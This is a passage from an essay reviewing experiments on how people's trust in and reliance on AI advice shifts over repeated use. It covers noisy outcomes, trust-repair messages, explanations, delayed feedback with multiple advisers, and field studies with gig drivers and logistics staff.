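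Participants judged whether the AI was right and got no feedback. On familiar pictures, they spotted its mistakes almost perfectly for shapes and about 90% of the time for animals. On unfamiliar pictures, their judgements were no better than chance.

The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Participants used the familiar pictures to decide how much to believe its answers about the unfamiliar ones. If the AI had just named a familiar picture correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 62%.

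Testing the AI on familiar pictures changes how much people rely on it overall, but not how well they tell its correct advice from its mistakes. It helps people only if the AI is about equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. An AI that does well on common cases may do badly on rare ones, and people who test it on pictures they know would then accept too many of its mistakes on pictures they don't.

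Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the AI's accuracy dropped. When accuracy improved again, trust recovered only partly, unless the AI also gave a message meant to restore it. Before the last ten trials, some participants read an apology, a promise to do better, a denial of responsibility or an announcement that the developers had updated the model. The announcement was the most effective, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than in the group that read no message, and higher than before the errors. The apology was the second most effective, and the denial was the least.

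The AI was equally accurate in all of these groups, so the differences came from the messages alone. One announcement raised trust by about as much as an accuracy of twenty percent had lowered it. People have good reason to give old errors less weight after a real update, but if the update fixed nothing, an announcement could lead them to disregard what they had usefully learned from those errors.

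Explaining the error itself may have a similar effect. The University of Twente's *PhD defence Esther Kox* describes an experiment by Kox in which an AI agent failed to warn participants of an approaching enemy during a simulated mission. Trust recovered only if the agent then expressed regret, and it recovered more if the agent also explained what had happened. So an explanation can make people learn less from a bad outcome, as well as make wrong advice more convincing beforehand.

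### When good advice turns out badly

Chance makes outcomes harder to learn from. If an AI gives good advice 84% of the time, but luck reverses the result in one case out of five, so that good advice looks bad or bad advice looks good, the AI will seem to be right only about 70% of the time. More than half of its apparent mistakes will be good advice that turned out badly.

Noise harms learning about explanations even more. In the earlier invented example, advice with a weak-looking explanation would seem to be right 61% of the time instead of 68%, and other advice 74% instead of 89%. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 13, and a user would need more than three times as many cases to detect it with the same confidence.

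Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, tested explanations in a task with noisy outcomes. Their 609 participants managed an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves in one version and between 50 and 950 in the other. If the best order in the second version were 600 loaves, demand would still differ from it by about 236 loaves on average, so a manager who followed perfect advice would often run out of bread or have many loaves left over.

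Participants completed five rounds alone. In each of the next thirty, most saw an AI's recommendation after choosing their own order, and could then keep their order or adopt the AI's. When they were introduced to the AI, some groups also received an explanation of why it recommended what it did, how it calculated the order step by step, or both. Another group saw the AI's total profit so far beside their own.

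| What participants received | Recommendations followed | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 45% | 4.1 |
| Why the AI recommends an order | 47% | 4.2 |
| How it calculates the order | 40% | 3.9 |
| Both explanations | 36% | 4.3 |
| The AI's running profit | 48% | 4.8 |

Explaining the calculation made people follow the AI less. Altintas and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the explanation thought they could do the calculation better themselves. They were usually wrong, since only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the AI. The explanation led to too little reliance, so the experiment can't measure overreliance.

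It does offer a rare look at how the effect of explanations changes while people see outcomes. In the researchers' fitted trends, people with both explanations followed the AI about 15 percentage points less than people with only the recommendation at the start of the thirty rounds, and about 4 points less at the end. People who had read why the AI made its recommendations went from about 5 points below the recommendation-only group to about 7 above it. The first difference shrank, as it would if the effect were fading, but the second reversed. In both cases, reliance rose relative to the recommendation-only group.

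People may have learned from the bread shop's results that their own calculations were no better than the AI's. They may also have forgotten an explanation they had read only once. Everyone saw outcomes, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

When demand was unpredictable, people came to rely less on a good adviser. Participants in the more uncertain version began by following the AI much more often than those in the stable version, but their use of it fell by about one percentage point per round, and by the end they followed it slightly less often than the stable group. Someone who judges each recommendation by that day's sales will see many apparent failures. Participants in the speed-dating experiments similarly relied less on the advice after a single unlucky estimate.

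Explanations did not clearly change the effect of uncertainty on reliance, although the margin of error was about 15 points. Altintas and colleagues didn't analyse how people reacted to individual bad days, so it is unknown whether an explanation helps users stick with good advice after an unlucky result, or makes them stick with bad advice.

The running profit gave people a better way to judge the AI, because good and bad luck partly cancel out in a total. It raised trust at both levels of uncertainty, but people who saw it did not follow the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the AI's recommendations.

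### Delayed outcomes and several advisers

If an outcome comes only after a series of decisions, users also have to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, observed 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. Over six games, they could receive 84 recommendations but only six final scores. They could also watch the score change during play, but any change might have resulted from several earlier decisions.

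Players scored best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived, so players had most to gain by overruling it. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after bad games players often changed that instead. They switched from attacking early, as the other adviser recommended, to attacking late, and kept the approach to defence that was lowering their scores.

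Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser, but they inferred the blame from the players' moves. A player who delayed an attack may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve. The researchers asked players about each adviser after every game but have not yet analysed the answers. The best strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. Half of the players saw the advisers' confidence scores, but the researchers don't report how they compared with the other half. No player saw reasons for the advice.

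Still, the difficulty would be at least as great with explanations. A user who can't tell which of 14 recommendations failed also can't tell which explanation was misleading. If they blame the wrong adviser, they will reject more of its good advice and keep accepting the other's mistakes.

### Days, weeks and years of use

Real work can combine all of these difficulties. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave a tool to 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash. It recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it on seven days within two weeks and compared the estimates with their actual earnings. These outcomes were real but incomplete, because drivers who ignored a recommended hour never learned what they would have made.

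On about half of the days, drivers felt they had earned roughly what the tool estimated. The other days were split almost evenly between those when they felt they had earned more and those when they felt they had earned less. In the researchers' fitted model, trust on the first day was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale if earnings at least matched the estimate than if they fell short. The gap had closed by about the fifth day, mostly because trust after disappointing days rose.

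The drivers may have learned that one bad day is weak evidence about the tool. But only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days, and those who disliked the tool may have dropped out. Chen and colleagues also found that drivers trusted the tool more when it gave a range of possible earnings instead of a single figure, perhaps because a range prepares people for bad days. But a range is not an explanation, so the study doesn't measure the effect of explanations.

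A field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues (2022) comes closer. As Altintas and colleagues describe it, a retailer was replacing a simple restocking formula that staff could understand with a neural network that they couldn't. Staff followed the neural network more than the formula. In interviews, managers said they had used their understanding of the formula to confirm what they already thought. But the systems differed in more than how easy they were to understand, and Altintas and colleagues report no trend over time.

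*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied explanations over repeated use, but with only eight people. Its system answers people's questions about how it interprets an image. The larger studies over days or weeks don't compare explained advice with unexplained recommendations from the first day to the last.

Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, covers repeated use most broadly. Besides the legal experiments, it includes a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. The two-week experiment varied the AI's performance, how the researchers presented the AI and how uncertain the task was, but apparently not explanations. Kahr concludes that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour and cause temporary overreliance or underreliance. People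 also grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became familiar with it, sometimes inappropriately.

Some of that tolerance makes sense, because one more error should hardly change the opinion of someone who has seen an AI handle hundreds of cases. But it becomes a problem if the AI gets worse, for instance after an update or when the work changes, because a long record of good advice makes people slow to notice.
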